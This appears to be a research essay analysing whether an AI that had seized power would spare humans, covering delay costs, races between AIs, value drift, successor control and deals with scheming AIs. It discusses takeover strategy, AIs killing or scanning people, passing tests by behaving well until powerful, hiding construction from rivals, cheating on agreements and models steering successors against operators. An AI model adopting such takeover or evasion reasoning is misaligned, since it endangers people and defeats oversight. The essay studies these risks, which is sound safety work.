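Suppose disasters have a 1% chance each year of destroying everything on Earth. A month's delay then adds a 0.083% chance of losing Earth, but the project ends only if the backups fail too. With a motive of one millionth, the AI can wait if the chance of all the backups failing is below about one in 830. With a motive of one billionth, that chance has to be below one in 830,000. If each backup had a one in ten chance of failing, three would be enough in the first case and six in the second (calculated here). This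 holds only if the failures are independent, and six copies of an untested design could easily share a flaw.

Backups also protect a patient AI much better than an impatient one. If Earth is lost and the surviving copy needs 30 years to catch up, a patient AI loses less than six billionths of its final reach. An AI that discounts at 1% a year loses 26% of its total value, so its backup removes only about three-quarters of the loss from a disaster on Earth (calculated here). Distance wouldn't protect the copies if a second superintelligence pursued them or if their own goals changed.

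### One chance in a hundred million

Even with good backups, an AI with a motive of one billionth needs the hazard added by a month's delay to be below roughly one in a hundred million a year. It might be confident that the hazard from asteroids is that low, but it could hardly be confident that the total from all dangers is, since even a tiny chance that it had overlooked a serious one could take the hazard over the limit.

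But only the extra danger from waiting counts, and it can be negative, since hurrying might be more dangerous. The AI can go by its best estimate of the difference between the two risks, however uncertain, and doesn't have to know that difference to within one part in a hundred million.

This gives people little protection if the motive is tiny. Suppose the AI's estimate of how waiting changes its risk is equally likely to fall anywhere from one in a million safer to one in a million more dangerous. A motive of one billionth then changes its decision in only about one in 2,000 cases (calculated here). In almost all the others, whether people survive depends on which option looks safer to the AI, and hardly at all on whether it cares about them. The argument that an AI would spare people because it would lose little by doing so relies on tiny motives being decisive, which requires the risks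 of the two options to be almost equal.

All of this assumes that the AI would do such a calculation. Levin doubts it because, in his view, current models that defy people are usually in a hallucinatory, psychotic or self-consciously malicious state. An AI in such a state might harm people even at risk to itself.

### The dangers of haste

A reasonable AI might well decide that hurrying is riskier than waiting, partly because it starts out depending on people. Robots are scarce, as Binder points out, and human workers keep the power stations, mines and chip factories running. If the AI killed these workers before it could replace them, it would halt its own growth. That gives it a strong reason to be careful in the first months, but the reason weakens as robots take over the work. The industry that endangers people grows at the same time, so they would lose this protection at about the point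 when they most needed it.

The AI also can't be certain that it has won. Christiano suggests that people might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won overwhelmingly, then give resources to those that behave kindly. Suppose an AI thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that it was in such a test, and that the reward for behaving well was worth a thousandth of everything it wanted. Behaving well would then gain it one billionth of that total value in expectation (calculated here). That could offset about 67 times the reach it loses by waiting a month, but not much added risk of being destroyed or stopped.

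Even in a race across space, rushing can be a mistake. Sandberg imagines one group that takes 80% of a solar system's resources and heads for a destination 200 light years away at 83% of light speed, arriving in 240 years. With the resources left, a second group could reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years. Instead it settles nearby stars, pools the resources it finds there and then heads for the destination, arriving after 214 years. It can arrive first only if it spends between seven and forty years gathering resources.

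Sandberg also warns that nobody can enforce agreements over such distances once the expansion begins. If the settlers leave with bad rules, the resulting conflicts could cause enormous waste. He puts the possible loss from using resources too early, instead of saving them for the far future, at a factor of 10³⁰. An AI that took this seriously would spend years checking its plans before it launched anything toward another galaxy.

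That sort of caution comes too late to help people on Earth. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the launch comes about three decades after construction starts, and the AI could do its checking while building at full speed. Caution could save people only if the AI applied it to industry on Earth in the first months.

The AI does have one reason to be cautious then, since killing people can't be undone. Shulman mentions that people might be valuable for trade and science, and that the AI would be uncertain how other powerful beings would respond to what it had done. If it spares people, it can change its mind later. But it could keep most of these options open without keeping anyone alive. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, in which case it would only have to finish the scans before killing them.

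## What does waiting cost when other AIs are racing?

A single AI that holds all the power loses practically nothing by waiting a month, but if several AIs share power, the others keep building during that month. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano explains that a society of AIs gains almost nothing in the long run by starting a couple of days sooner, while one AI among them that does so may end up with a much larger share of the same total. He considered this competition the most likely reason for people to die after an AI takeover, since AIs at war with each other might have to build quickly or seize people's resources to win.

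This is also why Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes an exception for an industrial race between AIs that can't coordinate. He expects fast expansion even if only some of the AIs want it, unless the rest coordinate or fight to stop it.

### One month behind

Suppose two AIs each own half of all industry, and both halves double every year. One pauses for a month to let people reach safety, and the other carries on. The first AI's industry is then 2^(−1/12), or 0.944, times as big as its rival's, so its share of the total falls from 50% to 48.6%. If the two later divide everything within reach in proportion to their industry, the first AI gets 2.9% less than it would have without the pause. A patient AI with no rivals loses about one two-billionth as much by waiting a month.

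The result depends heavily on how fast industry grows (all figures calculated here).

| Industry doubles every | Share after a month's pause | Loss, as a fraction of its original half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 49.3% | 1.4% |
| 1 year | 48.6% | 2.9% |
| 6 months | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| 1 month | 33.3% | 33% |
| 1 week | 4.7% | 91% |

For a short pause, the loss is roughly

(1 − s) × g × τ

where s is the AI's own share, g is the growth rate and τ is the length of the pause. This has the same form as the price of delay, so a race adds (1 − s)g to the AI's combined yearly rate. For two equal AIs whose industry doubles every year, the addition is 35% a year. Even an AI with no time preference at all would act as if it discounted the future that steeply.

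A motive of one thousandth would then justify a pause of only about 25 hours. Greenblatt expects a motive larger than one thousandth to override most of the failures on his list, but justifying a month's pause in this race would require a motive about thirty times that size.

Waiting also leads to losses when the rival is much weaker. An AI with 99% of all industry would still lose about 0.06% of its holdings by pausing for a month. With a motive of one millionth, it would find the pause worthwhile only if its rivals held less than about one part in 60,000 (calculated here). The reassuring figures for a lone AI therefore apply only if it has very nearly all the power.

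Christiano's "couple of days" is harder to justify. With yearly doubling, a two-day pause reduces the AI's share from 50% to 49.9%, which is not a much smaller share. His claim requires either much faster growth (with weekly doubling, the share falls to 45%) or a fight in which a slight advantage decides the outcome. If the bigger side always wins, pausing takes the AI from an even chance of winning to none. Luck would probably reduce this loss. For example, if the odds of winning are the tenth power of the size ratio, a month's pause at yearly doubling lowers the AI's chance from 50% to 36% (calculated here).

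If one AI paused alone, it might not save anyone, because the other AI's factories would still overheat the planet. It would do better to keep building and divert some of its industry to shelters. If it diverted 1% at the start, it would end up with 49.7% of the total (calculated here). That loss is smaller than the loss from a month's pause, but still far larger than a tiny motive would justify. The shelters would also work only if the other AI left them alone.

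Soares replied to Christiano that he doesn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspects they disagree about how hard it is for one AI to gain a decisive advantage, which would end such a fight quickly.

How soon one AI wins matters for people. If industry starts at humanity's present power use, its waste heat reaches 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs after about six doublings. That would warm the planet roughly as strongly as today's added greenhouse gases do. It takes six years if power use doubles yearly and six months if it doubles monthly (calculated here). An AI that wins before then can slow down and lose only what an AI without rivals would lose by waiting. But the war itself could kill people much sooner than the heat.

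### When does a lead last?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country that leads in AI could end up with nearly all of the world's output. Much of its reasoning also applies to AIs. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. An AI that falls a month behind a rival therefore stays a month behind and keeps its 48.6% share for as long as both grow at the same rate.

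The gap widens if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger. Forethought considers this plausible once output can pay for more AI labour, which produces more output, although it notes that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. Its simplest model is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output and k sets the strength of the feedback. Output in this model becomes infinite on a finite date. Suppose two equal AIs are two years from that date when one of them pauses for a month. Just after the pause it has 48.9% of their combined output. A month before the leader's date it has a third, and three days before, about 8% (calculated here). Physical limits would halt real growth earlier, but a small lead could become a very large one before they did.

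This assumes that the AIs don't trade. Forethought points out that countries that trade extensively grow as one economy, so a leader can outgrow everyone else only if it starts with more than half of world output and can withstand cutting off trade with the others.

Copying also helps whoever is behind, because a follower can adopt inventions that the leader had to discover. Forethought finds this the most convincing objection to its own argument. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to stop once AIs do the research, since no human would hold the secrets and AIs would be easier to keep quiet. He thinks a head start of years would definitely be enough to outgrow the world, and a head start of months might be, if nobody attacked or imposed a very strong embargo. But an AI that pauses heavy industry for people's sake can continue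 its research, so it needn't fall a full month behind in technology.

Limits on resources can erase a lead. If each AI has its own territory and can grow only until it has used everything there, the slower one reaches the same size a month later, so it loses hardly more than an AI with no rivals would. But if the territory is unclaimed, the leader can claim more of it while ahead. Forethought argues that a country with a temporary lead could make its advantage permanent by taking the solar system's resources. It leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of those resources or more than 90%.

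### First claims in space

*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that sunlight is the most important thing to claim. In its scenario, one group mines asteroids to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm grows by the same feedback as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, and after four years the collectors cover about 80 times their original area. If the group began by investing $500 million, a competitor starting four years later would need $40 billion to catch up.

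At that average pace, a month's head start gives the leader about 10% more area, and an otherwise equal rival ends up with 47.7% of the total (calculated here), slightly less than with yearly doubling. The estimate comes partly from an unpublished model, whose author describes his construction times as a subjective opinion.

He also doubts that several owners could share the Sun peacefully, because anyone can shade a rival's collectors by building closer in. One commenter agrees that a year's lead would be decisive, and so expects every group with the technology to start as soon as it can, leaving no one with such a lead. Another suspects that Earth has enough room for growth that the contest would be settled before anyone needs the Sun.

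Beyond the solar system, a rule of "finders keepers" would be much harsher than a division by size. If two AIs launch equally fast probes from the same place, the one that leaves a month earlier arrives a month earlier everywhere, and could claim every galaxy. But the later AI could overtake it with slightly faster probes. At around 80% of light speed, probes going to a galaxy a billion light years away would make up the month by traveling one part in 15 billion faster. Probes going to the nearest star would have to travel about 1.6% faster (calculated here). So leaving first matters mostly for nearby stars, and better engines matter more for distant galaxies.

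Whether an early arrival can keep what it finds depends on whether defence is easier than attack. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first can hold them indefinitely. The forum post's author expects defence to gain the advantage only later, because a first arrival would probably have a lead of no more than a few years, too little to build sophisticated defences, and fights between spacecraft favour the attacker. Once both sides have Dyson swarms, the author guesses that a defender could hold off an attack with a fifth of the attacker's energy.

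If defence is easier than attack, an AI that loses part of its share can't win it back, but the loss is limited because a rival with 51.4% of the resources can't take the other 48.6%. If attack is easier, the same small gap could lead to total defeat. An AI that doesn't know which is easier has good reason to fear even a short pause, particularly in the first years, when attack probably has the advantage.

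### Burning the cosmic commons

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models an unrestrained race to colonize the stars. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" towards the next one. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land owns it. Colonists differ in what they want, but after enough generations only those that move fastest are still at the frontier.

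If a colony stays for s years and its seeds then fly a distance x at speed v, a generation takes s + x/v years. The frontier advances at

x / (s + x/v)

Under the fastest sustainable strategy, each colony stays only long enough to launch the seeds needed to produce one successful new colony on average, because staying longer would slow the frontier down. Most seeds die on the way, so each colony must grow enormously just to keep the frontier moving. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Anyone who stopped to build something lasting would lose the lead, and presumably so would anyone who stopped to spare the inhabitants.

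In the two cases where Hanson can prove a result, colonists should launch only after growth at home slows, because until then they gain more by waiting and building. He infers that colonists with these preferences wouldn't leave the solar system until economic growth rates, which have tended to rise through history, had started to fall. The model therefore doesn't imply that racing AIs would leave Earth at once. This is bad for people, because the first stage of such a race would be an industrial boom where they live.

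Hanson's selection effect needs many generations, so it is a weak guide to the first months after a takeover. Sandberg notes that the effect relies on short hops between settlements. If probes fly straight from the Sun to distant galaxies, selection has few generations to act on, although competition within the expanding civilisation could still change its strategy. Two AIs on Earth don't need selection to make them hurry, because each can see what it would lose by stopping.

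Hanson also left coordination among colonies for later work. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), he writes that how humanity's descendants treat the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate their behaviour "during a crucial era".

### Could the AIs agree to slow down?

In a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses Hanson's race as an example of a negative-sum dynamic, in which competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. His solution is for the participants to foresee this and bind themselves with "suitably credible and stable commitments". He admits that this is hard, but sees some hope that better technology will make it easier.

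An agreement between the AIs to pause would greatly improve people's chances of being spared. If both AIs pause for the same month, each keeps its 50% and loses only 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of its final reach, as a lone AI would. If only one pauses to spare people, it loses 2.9%.

At least one AI has to want people spared, or nobody would propose the pause. One may be enough, since it could compensate the other for waiting. If the second AI is patient and indifferent to people, compensating it roughly doubles the first AI's loss, to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of its holdings. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its holdings to spare people would accept a loss more than thirty times that size, and could compensate 65 such rivals of equal size. But if the second AI discounts the future by 1% a year, it loses 0.083% of its value by waiting and would want at least that much in return (calculated here).

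The indifferent AI could also ask for far more than it loses, or threaten people to get it. Greenblatt mentions threats as one reason an AI might harm people deliberately. If an AI visibly cares about people, its rivals can threaten them to put pressure on it.

Each side then has to check that the other has stopped. Factories big enough to heat a planet would be easy to see from orbit, so a pause on Earth seems fairly easy to verify, but a pause in space is harder to check. The forum post on Dyson swarms suggests that thin collectors turned edge-on to Earth would be almost invisible to telescopes here, and that a builder could hide on the far side of the Sun. Its author is only about 20% sure that anyone could get away with this, and even then not for long. Hiding would be harder still if other AIs had their own telescopes around the solar system.

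Faster growth makes an agreed pause harder to police and increases what an AI loses by pausing alone. If industry doubles yearly, an AI that secretly keeps building through the agreed month ends up with 51.4% of the total, which is 2.9% more than its original half. Suppose that getting caught by its rival would leave it with only half its original share. A detection chance of about 5.5% is then enough to make cheating a bad bet. If industry doubles monthly, the cheat ends up with two-thirds, and the chance of detection has to exceed 40% to deter it (calculated here).

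Someone also has to impose the penalty for cheating, and no court or police force could punish AIs that have taken over the world. Each AI could threaten to resume building or to attack, but these threats are weak if the cheater is already stronger. The AIs might instead give control of key factories to a referee that they design together and can all inspect. Nobody has shown that AIs could build a referee they all had reason to trust.

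Fear of setting a precedent could help hold a deal together. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal resources. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who expects this might prefer a rule that nobody may outgrow the rest. Forethought doesn't find the argument decisive, partly because the bloc's members might be able to commit credibly to never splitting again.

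Existing rules might give the AIs a starting point for dividing resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) recommends early work on a legal framework for claims to resources beyond Earth, and argues that some agreements to share power are feasible only before AI progress accelerates. AIs that had overthrown human governments would have no duty to respect such a framework, but they might adopt its boundaries to avoid a dispute over where to draw their own.

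Some AIs might not bargain at all. Carlsmith describes "locusts", which want only to consume resources as fast as possible. Offering a locust more galaxies later in return for a pause now wouldn't work, because it wants to burn them quickly. A commenter on his talk is less worried about space, and thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defence is mostly easier than attack there. That would protect distant stars once somebody held them, but it would do little for people on Earth, where one AI that refused to pause could overheat the planet unless the others were able to stop it.

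## Could the AI's values drift while it waits?

An AI in a race can lose resources to its rivals or to a later version of itself with different goals. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their goals from modification.

The AI judges every option by the goals it has now. If it wants paperclips and its goals change to staples, the future will contain fewer paperclips. The later version would approve of the change, but the current version makes the decision. Value drift can be worse for the AI than destruction, because a surviving copy might take up a destroyed AI's work, whereas a drifted AI would defend its resources against that copy.

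Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He also allows for exceptional systems that want to change their goals. A hyperbolic discounter that rewrites itself to keep today's priorities would be one. An AI might also adopt a new goal to make a promise credible, if its partners could inspect its goals. In both cases, the AI expects the change to serve its current goals, so neither counts as drift, which covers only changes the AI would not have chosen.

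### What does a change of goals cost?

Value drift adds to the AI's hazard rate in proportion to how much value the change would destroy. If the AI's values have a 1% chance per year of changing completely, a month's delay lowers its expected total value by 0.083%, as with any other 1% hazard. If the changed AI would still deliver 90% of what the original wanted, the loss is only 0.0083% (calculated here).

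The size of the loss depends on the kind of goal as well as on how far it drifts. Suppose an AI cares only about paperclips and values each one equally. If its successor also came to value staples, but only half as much, it would still make only paperclips, and the original AI would lose nothing. If the successor came to value staples slightly more than paperclips, it would make only staples, and the original AI would lose everything.

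When an AI's goals have diminishing returns, the loss from drift grows more smoothly. If an AI divides its resources equally between two aims, a successor that divided them 51 to 49 would be as bad, judged by the original AI's values, as losing 0.02% of all resources. A 60 to 40 split would be equivalent to losing 2% (calculated here for logarithmic returns). Drift ten times as large causes about a hundred times the loss, so an AI that catches drift early loses very little.

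A small concern for people could disappear in this way. If that concern makes up a billionth of what the AI values, a successor that lacks it is only about a billionth less valuable to the AI, so the AI would devote almost no resources to preventing the loss. An AI that spared people during the industrial boom might therefore produce successors that don't spare them.

### How could it happen?

An AI that keeps learning from its work may pick up habits it didn't intend. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) gives a small example in which an agent that keeps solving problems by direct reasoning, without its tools, gradually learns to avoid them. The paper also studies groups of agents, in which bad habits spread by imitation.

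An AI's values can drift without an attacker. *SEABench* (2026) examines whether agents that update their own instructions, memories or parameters make changes that help with today's tasks, or please a user, but lead to unsafe behaviour later. A survey, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), describes two ways such self-updating erodes alignment. Self-training makes a model refuse harmful requests less often, and accumulated experiences can contain unsafe patterns that override its original constraints.

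Copies of the AI can also drift separately. Two copies that start out identical will learn different things if one runs mines and the other designs probes. If the AI's goals are not separate from its skills, updating the skills could change each copy's goals in a different way.

A more capable successor could have different goals from the start, because the AI might not understand its own design well enough to check the result. Language models show some interest in their successors. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gave models influence over how their successors would be built. When a model's idea of what it is could carry over to the successor, the model made the successor a continuation of itself about half the time, against the operator's instruction. Models chose to keep authority over the successor after retirement less often, between 0% and 17% of the time depending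 on their self-conception. But continuing a model's identity may not preserve its goals. A model that identified with its family of models, for example, might welcome a successor with different goals.

An AI's goals could also be a compromise between parts that want different things. Suppose one part wants paperclips, another wants staples, and they split resources equally because they are equally powerful. If the paperclip part comes to control 60% of the factories, it can demand a new deal, and the AI's overall behaviour changes even though neither part's goal has changed. The parts could avoid this by building a successor that gives both aims a fixed weight, but each would have to check that the successor was honest.

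### An AI with a control problem of its own

Designing a powerful successor puts an AI in much the same position as its human developers. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, uses this to argue that a paperclip-making AI might never try to take over. Gans, an economist, models the world as a "jungle" in which a more powerful agent can take everything a weaker one has. The AI starts with no power, and he makes two assumptions about how it could get some:

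- An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals.
- Becoming more powerful requires an AI that specialises in accumulating power.

The specialist would want power instead of paperclips, and would soon be stronger than the paperclip maker that switched it on. It could then take the paperclip maker's resources, and the paperclip maker would end up with no paperclips instead of a few. A superintelligent paperclip maker foresees this and leaves the specialist switched off. It can still safely use AIs that specialise in research, because they have no power to seize anything. Those AIs would not create a power-seeking AI either, since it could overpower them too.

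Gans argues that giving the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it gains would not solve the problem, because it could never be quite sure its work was finished. It would therefore keep gathering power, using resources that the paperclip maker wanted.

Gans accepts that his result fails if an AI can improve itself while staying committed to its original goals, and he leaves open whether it can. An AI could also get around his first assumption by copying itself. A faithful copy of the paperclip maker would want paperclips too, so the two would have no conflict however powerful the copy became. Thompson considers what he calls a harder case, in which the superintelligence is strong enough to control any AIs that work for it.

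An AI that has already taken power has evidently overcome this obstacle once, but would face it again if it wanted to build something stronger than itself. If the industrial boom required such a successor, the AI would have a reason to wait until it could trust one, and people would be safer in the meantime. Gans's argument gives the AI no reason to wait if ordinary copies can run the factories.

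### Keeping a goal for a billion years

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to store complex values digitally and preserve them accurately for a very long time. Institutions built on such AI could become so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate intelligent action would interrupt them.

Digital storage helps an AI keep its values from drifting because it can compare copies and repair any that differ. Suppose a description of its goals takes up a billion bits, and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of a single random bit flipping. Every month, the AI compares the copies and corrects any differences by majority vote. An error survives only if the same bit has flipped in most of the copies (calculated here).

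| Copies | Chance that an error survives a monthly check | Chance over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically certain |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 28,000 |
| 5 | 10⁻²⁶ | 1 in 8 × 10¹⁵ |

Going from three copies to five makes a surviving error about 300 billion times less likely. As with backups against physical disasters, this holds only if the copies fail independently. Adding copies would not protect against a bug in the program that compares them, or an intruder who can alter them all.

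An accurate record is also useless unless the AI still acts on it. That would be easy to arrange if its goals were in a separate file that the rest of the system consulted, but whatever goals today's language models have are mixed in with everything else they have learned. An AI built the same way would have to save complete working copies of itself. It could restore a copy after noticing a change, or run one and ask whether it approved of a proposed successor.

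The old copy might not understand the question. To judge a design based on new science, it would first have to learn the science, and learning can change its goals. The AI could ask many fresh copies and discard them afterwards, so that any changes at least wouldn't accumulate.

### What happens to goals in language-model agents?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Emails and news stories then pushed the model towards a competing goal, such as profit. The drift score is the share of its budget that the model invested according to the original goal without this pressure, minus the share under pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

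When the instructions only stated the goal, every model drifted. After 30 rounds of trading, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those told to make a profit. Telling the models to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift significantly.

In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. The longer they spent on profit, the more they drifted, mainly because they failed to sell the stocks they had bought. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only minimally even after 64.

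To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random text, drift grew with the number of replies. This suggests that models copy patterns from their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

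Newer models resist the original pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found practically no drift over 30 rounds in any it tested. But several went wrong when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. In the hardest version, GPT-4o mini had spent 32 rounds on a temporary goal and then failed to switch back properly. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right portfolio within ten rounds of taking over. Most of the others identified the correct goal but kept the old stocks.

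A model's own values may also affect how it drifts. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow while they wrote software, and found they drifted much more readily in some directions than in others. It identifies three likely factors: how well the rule fits the model's values, outside pressure, and the material accumulated in the model's working record.

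These results are weak evidence about an AI that can edit and check itself. The portfolio managers' goals came from written instructions, and their parameters never changed. A model that neglects emissions after dozens of emails about profit has become worse at following instructions, but this doesn't show that its goals have changed. Restarting the model with a clean record would remove the drift.

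The inherited mistakes are more relevant, because an AI that consults a saved copy has to tell the copy what has happened since, and a record of drifted behaviour might lead it into the same errors. GPT-5.1's resistance suggests better training can fix this, at least in a simple setting.

*SAHOO* (2026) is closer to the case of an AI that improves itself. Its monitor tracks changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern of a system's output over repeated rounds of self-improvement. On three kinds of task, quality rose while alignment, as the monitor measured it, stayed stable. The paper leaves for later work whether the monitor can withstand deliberate evasion. An AI checking a successor would need to know this, since a system whose goals had changed could still give the same answers to familiar questions.

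### Does waiting make drift more likely?

Time alone does little to change a well-preserved goal. Learning, copying and redesign are more likely to change it, but an AI can postpone these just as it can postpone building factories. If it ran an unchanged version of itself for a month while people moved into shelters, the delay would add almost no drift. Redesigning itself during that month would risk changing its values, though it might have taken that risk anyway.

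Expansion makes drift harder to correct. Copies on Earth can compare their values many times a second, but sending a question to a colony 100 light years away and getting an answer takes two centuries. By then the colony might have drifted far enough to refuse correction. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan launches probes toward hundreds of millions of galaxies within a few hours, so a design flaw could spread to all of them before anyone noticed.

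To get much out of distant galaxies, the AI needs its goals to survive for about a billion years. For 90% of its colonies to keep those goals that long, the yearly chance of drift in each must be about one in 10 billion. At that rate, drift during an extra month of waiting would lose the AI less than one part in 100 billion of its total value, which is even less than it would lose from galaxies moving out of reach (calculated here). An AI that can't get the risk this low will lose most of the distant galaxies to drift no matter when it starts, so it would put more weight on early resources, much as an impatient AI does.

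The risk of drift may be high at first and fall once the AI has good safeguards. In that case, delay increases the risk only if it postpones the safeguards. The AI could keep working on them while heavy industry paused, unless it needed a lot of new hardware to develop them.

An AI can benefit from waiting if it uses the time to test a successor. Suppose a new design has a 1% chance of hidden goals that would ruin the project, and another month of testing would lower this to 0.9%. A patient AI would gain 0.1% of its total value, about 67 million times what it would lose from resources moving out of reach during that month (calculated here). But the extra month might reveal nothing, because a successor that recognised the test could behave well until it had power.

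The extra month protects people only if industry has to wait too, but the AI could leave trusted copies to keep industry growing. Growth would have to slow if it depended on the successor, for example to design robots that the existing copies couldn't. Growth might also slow if industry was adding copies faster than the AI could check them, although more copies would also mean more checkers.

An AI in a race might release the successor untested. Even without rivals, an AI that discounted the future by 5% a year would skip the extra month of testing, because it would lose 0.42% of its value by waiting and gain only 0.1% from the test.

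## Does impatience make an AI more or less dangerous to people?

Once an AI has taken over, impatience makes it more dangerous to people, because it loses more by slowing down to spare them. Before a takeover, impatience may make it less dangerous. Seizing power takes time and most of the reward comes afterwards, so an AI that cares mainly about the near future has less reason to try.

Greenblatt of Redwood Research worries that an impatient AI would let people die, but he thinks most impatient AIs would care less about taking over, especially if much of the value would be gone by the time they finished, and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans. If he is right, AIs that take over will tend to be more patient than misaligned AIs in general.

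### Ten paperclips now

*Two stupid AI alignment ideas*, a LessWrong post, gives an extreme example. An AI under human control could steal some resources and make 10 extra paperclips, after which its developers would turn it off. If it behaved well for another week, it could take over and turn Earth into 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips. A patient AI would wait, but one with a discount rate of about 35% an hour would take the 10 paperclips and reveal that it is misaligned. If each hour removes 35% of a reward's value, the 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips a week away are worth about 0.0002 of a paperclip now (our calculation).

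*Can time preferences make AI safe?* applies the same reasoning to deception, which it treats as a kind of investment. A deceitful AI gives up some of what it wants now to get much more later, so a strong enough time preference should remove its reason to deceive.

An AI would have to be very impatient to give up on a takeover. In the paperclip example, an AI that discounted future rewards by less than about 31% an hour would still wait for the takeover. At 35% an hour, a reward a day away is worth only 0.003% of an immediate one (calculated here), so developers would struggle to get the AI to do tasks that take a day or more.

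### Which AIs does the argument rule out?

Real discount rates are probably far lower. The table compares what an AI loses by waiting a month after a takeover with what it loses because the takeover itself pays off late (calculated here).

| Yearly discount rate | Price of a month's delay after takeover | Value lost if takeover pays off in ten years | Value lost if it pays off in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
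| 0.0012% | 0.0001% | 0.012% | 0.0012% |
| 0.1% | 0.0083% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.083% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.83% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 8% | 99.995% | 63% |

The first row shows roughly the highest discount rate at which an AI with a motive of one millionth would accept a month's delay. At that rate, a ten-year wait reduces the value of a takeover by only 0.012%, which would hardly discourage an AI from seeking one. At 10% a year, the same wait reduces the value by 63%, which might discourage it. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 8,000, and an AI with a rate anywhere between them could be impatient enough to let people die but still patient enough to want power.

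Fish and colleagues measured discount rates of 3.8% to 11.4% a year in language models, in or near the top of this band. If those rates applied to a takeover, a ten-year wait would remove between a third and two-thirds of its value.

Even a 63% discount might not deter an AI from rebelling, because discounting makes a prize smaller without turning it into a loss. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) points out that a misaligned AI has little to lose by rebelling if its developers would modify it or shut it down as soon as it openly pursued its own goals. An AI with no other way to get what it wants should still prefer 37% of the prize to nothing.

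Impatience can deter an AI from a takeover only if the AI has something better to do in the meantime. Suppose it is sure of taking over in ten years, and people offer it half of what it would gain immediately. It prefers the offer if it discounts by more than 6.9% a year. For an offer of a hundredth, the rate has to be above 46%, and for a millionth, above 138% (calculated here). If the takeover paid off in one year, the AI would need discount rates ten times as high to prefer the same offers.

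Greenblatt's argument therefore excludes the most impatient AIs but not most of those in the band. AIs in the band could even make up a larger share of the AIs that take over than of all misaligned AIs. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all misaligned AIs are patient, 30% are in the band, and 20% are extremely impatient. If AIs in the band are 90% as likely to take over as patient ones, and extremely impatient AIs only 10% as likely, the band's share rises from 30% of all misaligned AIs to 34% of those that take over (calculated here).

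### What could people offer?

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes deals with AIs that secretly work against their developers but are probably too weak to take over. Such an AI has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and should expect a more capable successor to replace it. It could try to give the successor its own goals, but its developers have already failed to align one AI, and it would have to align another in secret.

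In the proposed deal, the developers donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI and the trustees might spend the money on computing time to work out what the AI values, give it to a cause the AI likes, or invest it. In return, the AI demonstrates that it is misaligned, stops sabotaging safety research, reports security holes it knows about, and doesn't try to take over.

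An impatient AI cares a great deal about when it gets paid. Redwood Research expects most of the money to stay in escrow, a fund that nobody can spend yet, until society is stable and people have better tools to check whether the AI kept its word. Redwood concedes that this won't work for an AI that strongly prefers to use its resources now. Such an AI minds waiting for payment as much as waiting for power, so if both would arrive in ten years, its impatience gives it no reason to prefer the deal.

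Investment returns could make an impatient AI more willing to wait. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, $100 set aside for ten years is worth $37 to it today, or $61 if the fund grows by 5% a year. If the economy doubled every year and the fund kept pace, the AI would be willing to wait (calculated here).

People would have to pay an impatient AI quickly. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests that payments an AI can use at once would appeal mostly to AIs with short horizons and modest aims. Such payments also require less trust, since nobody can take back what the AI has already used. But it may be impossible to pay some AIs at all, because they care only about what happens within a short stretch of text.

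Quick payment works best for things people can check quickly. An AI can immediately prove that it has been hiding an ability, but people can't verify until much later that it has kept a promise not to take over. If the AI is paid in full in advance, it has no further reason to keep that promise. A regular wage would give it something to lose each day, although an extremely impatient AI would care only about the next few payments.

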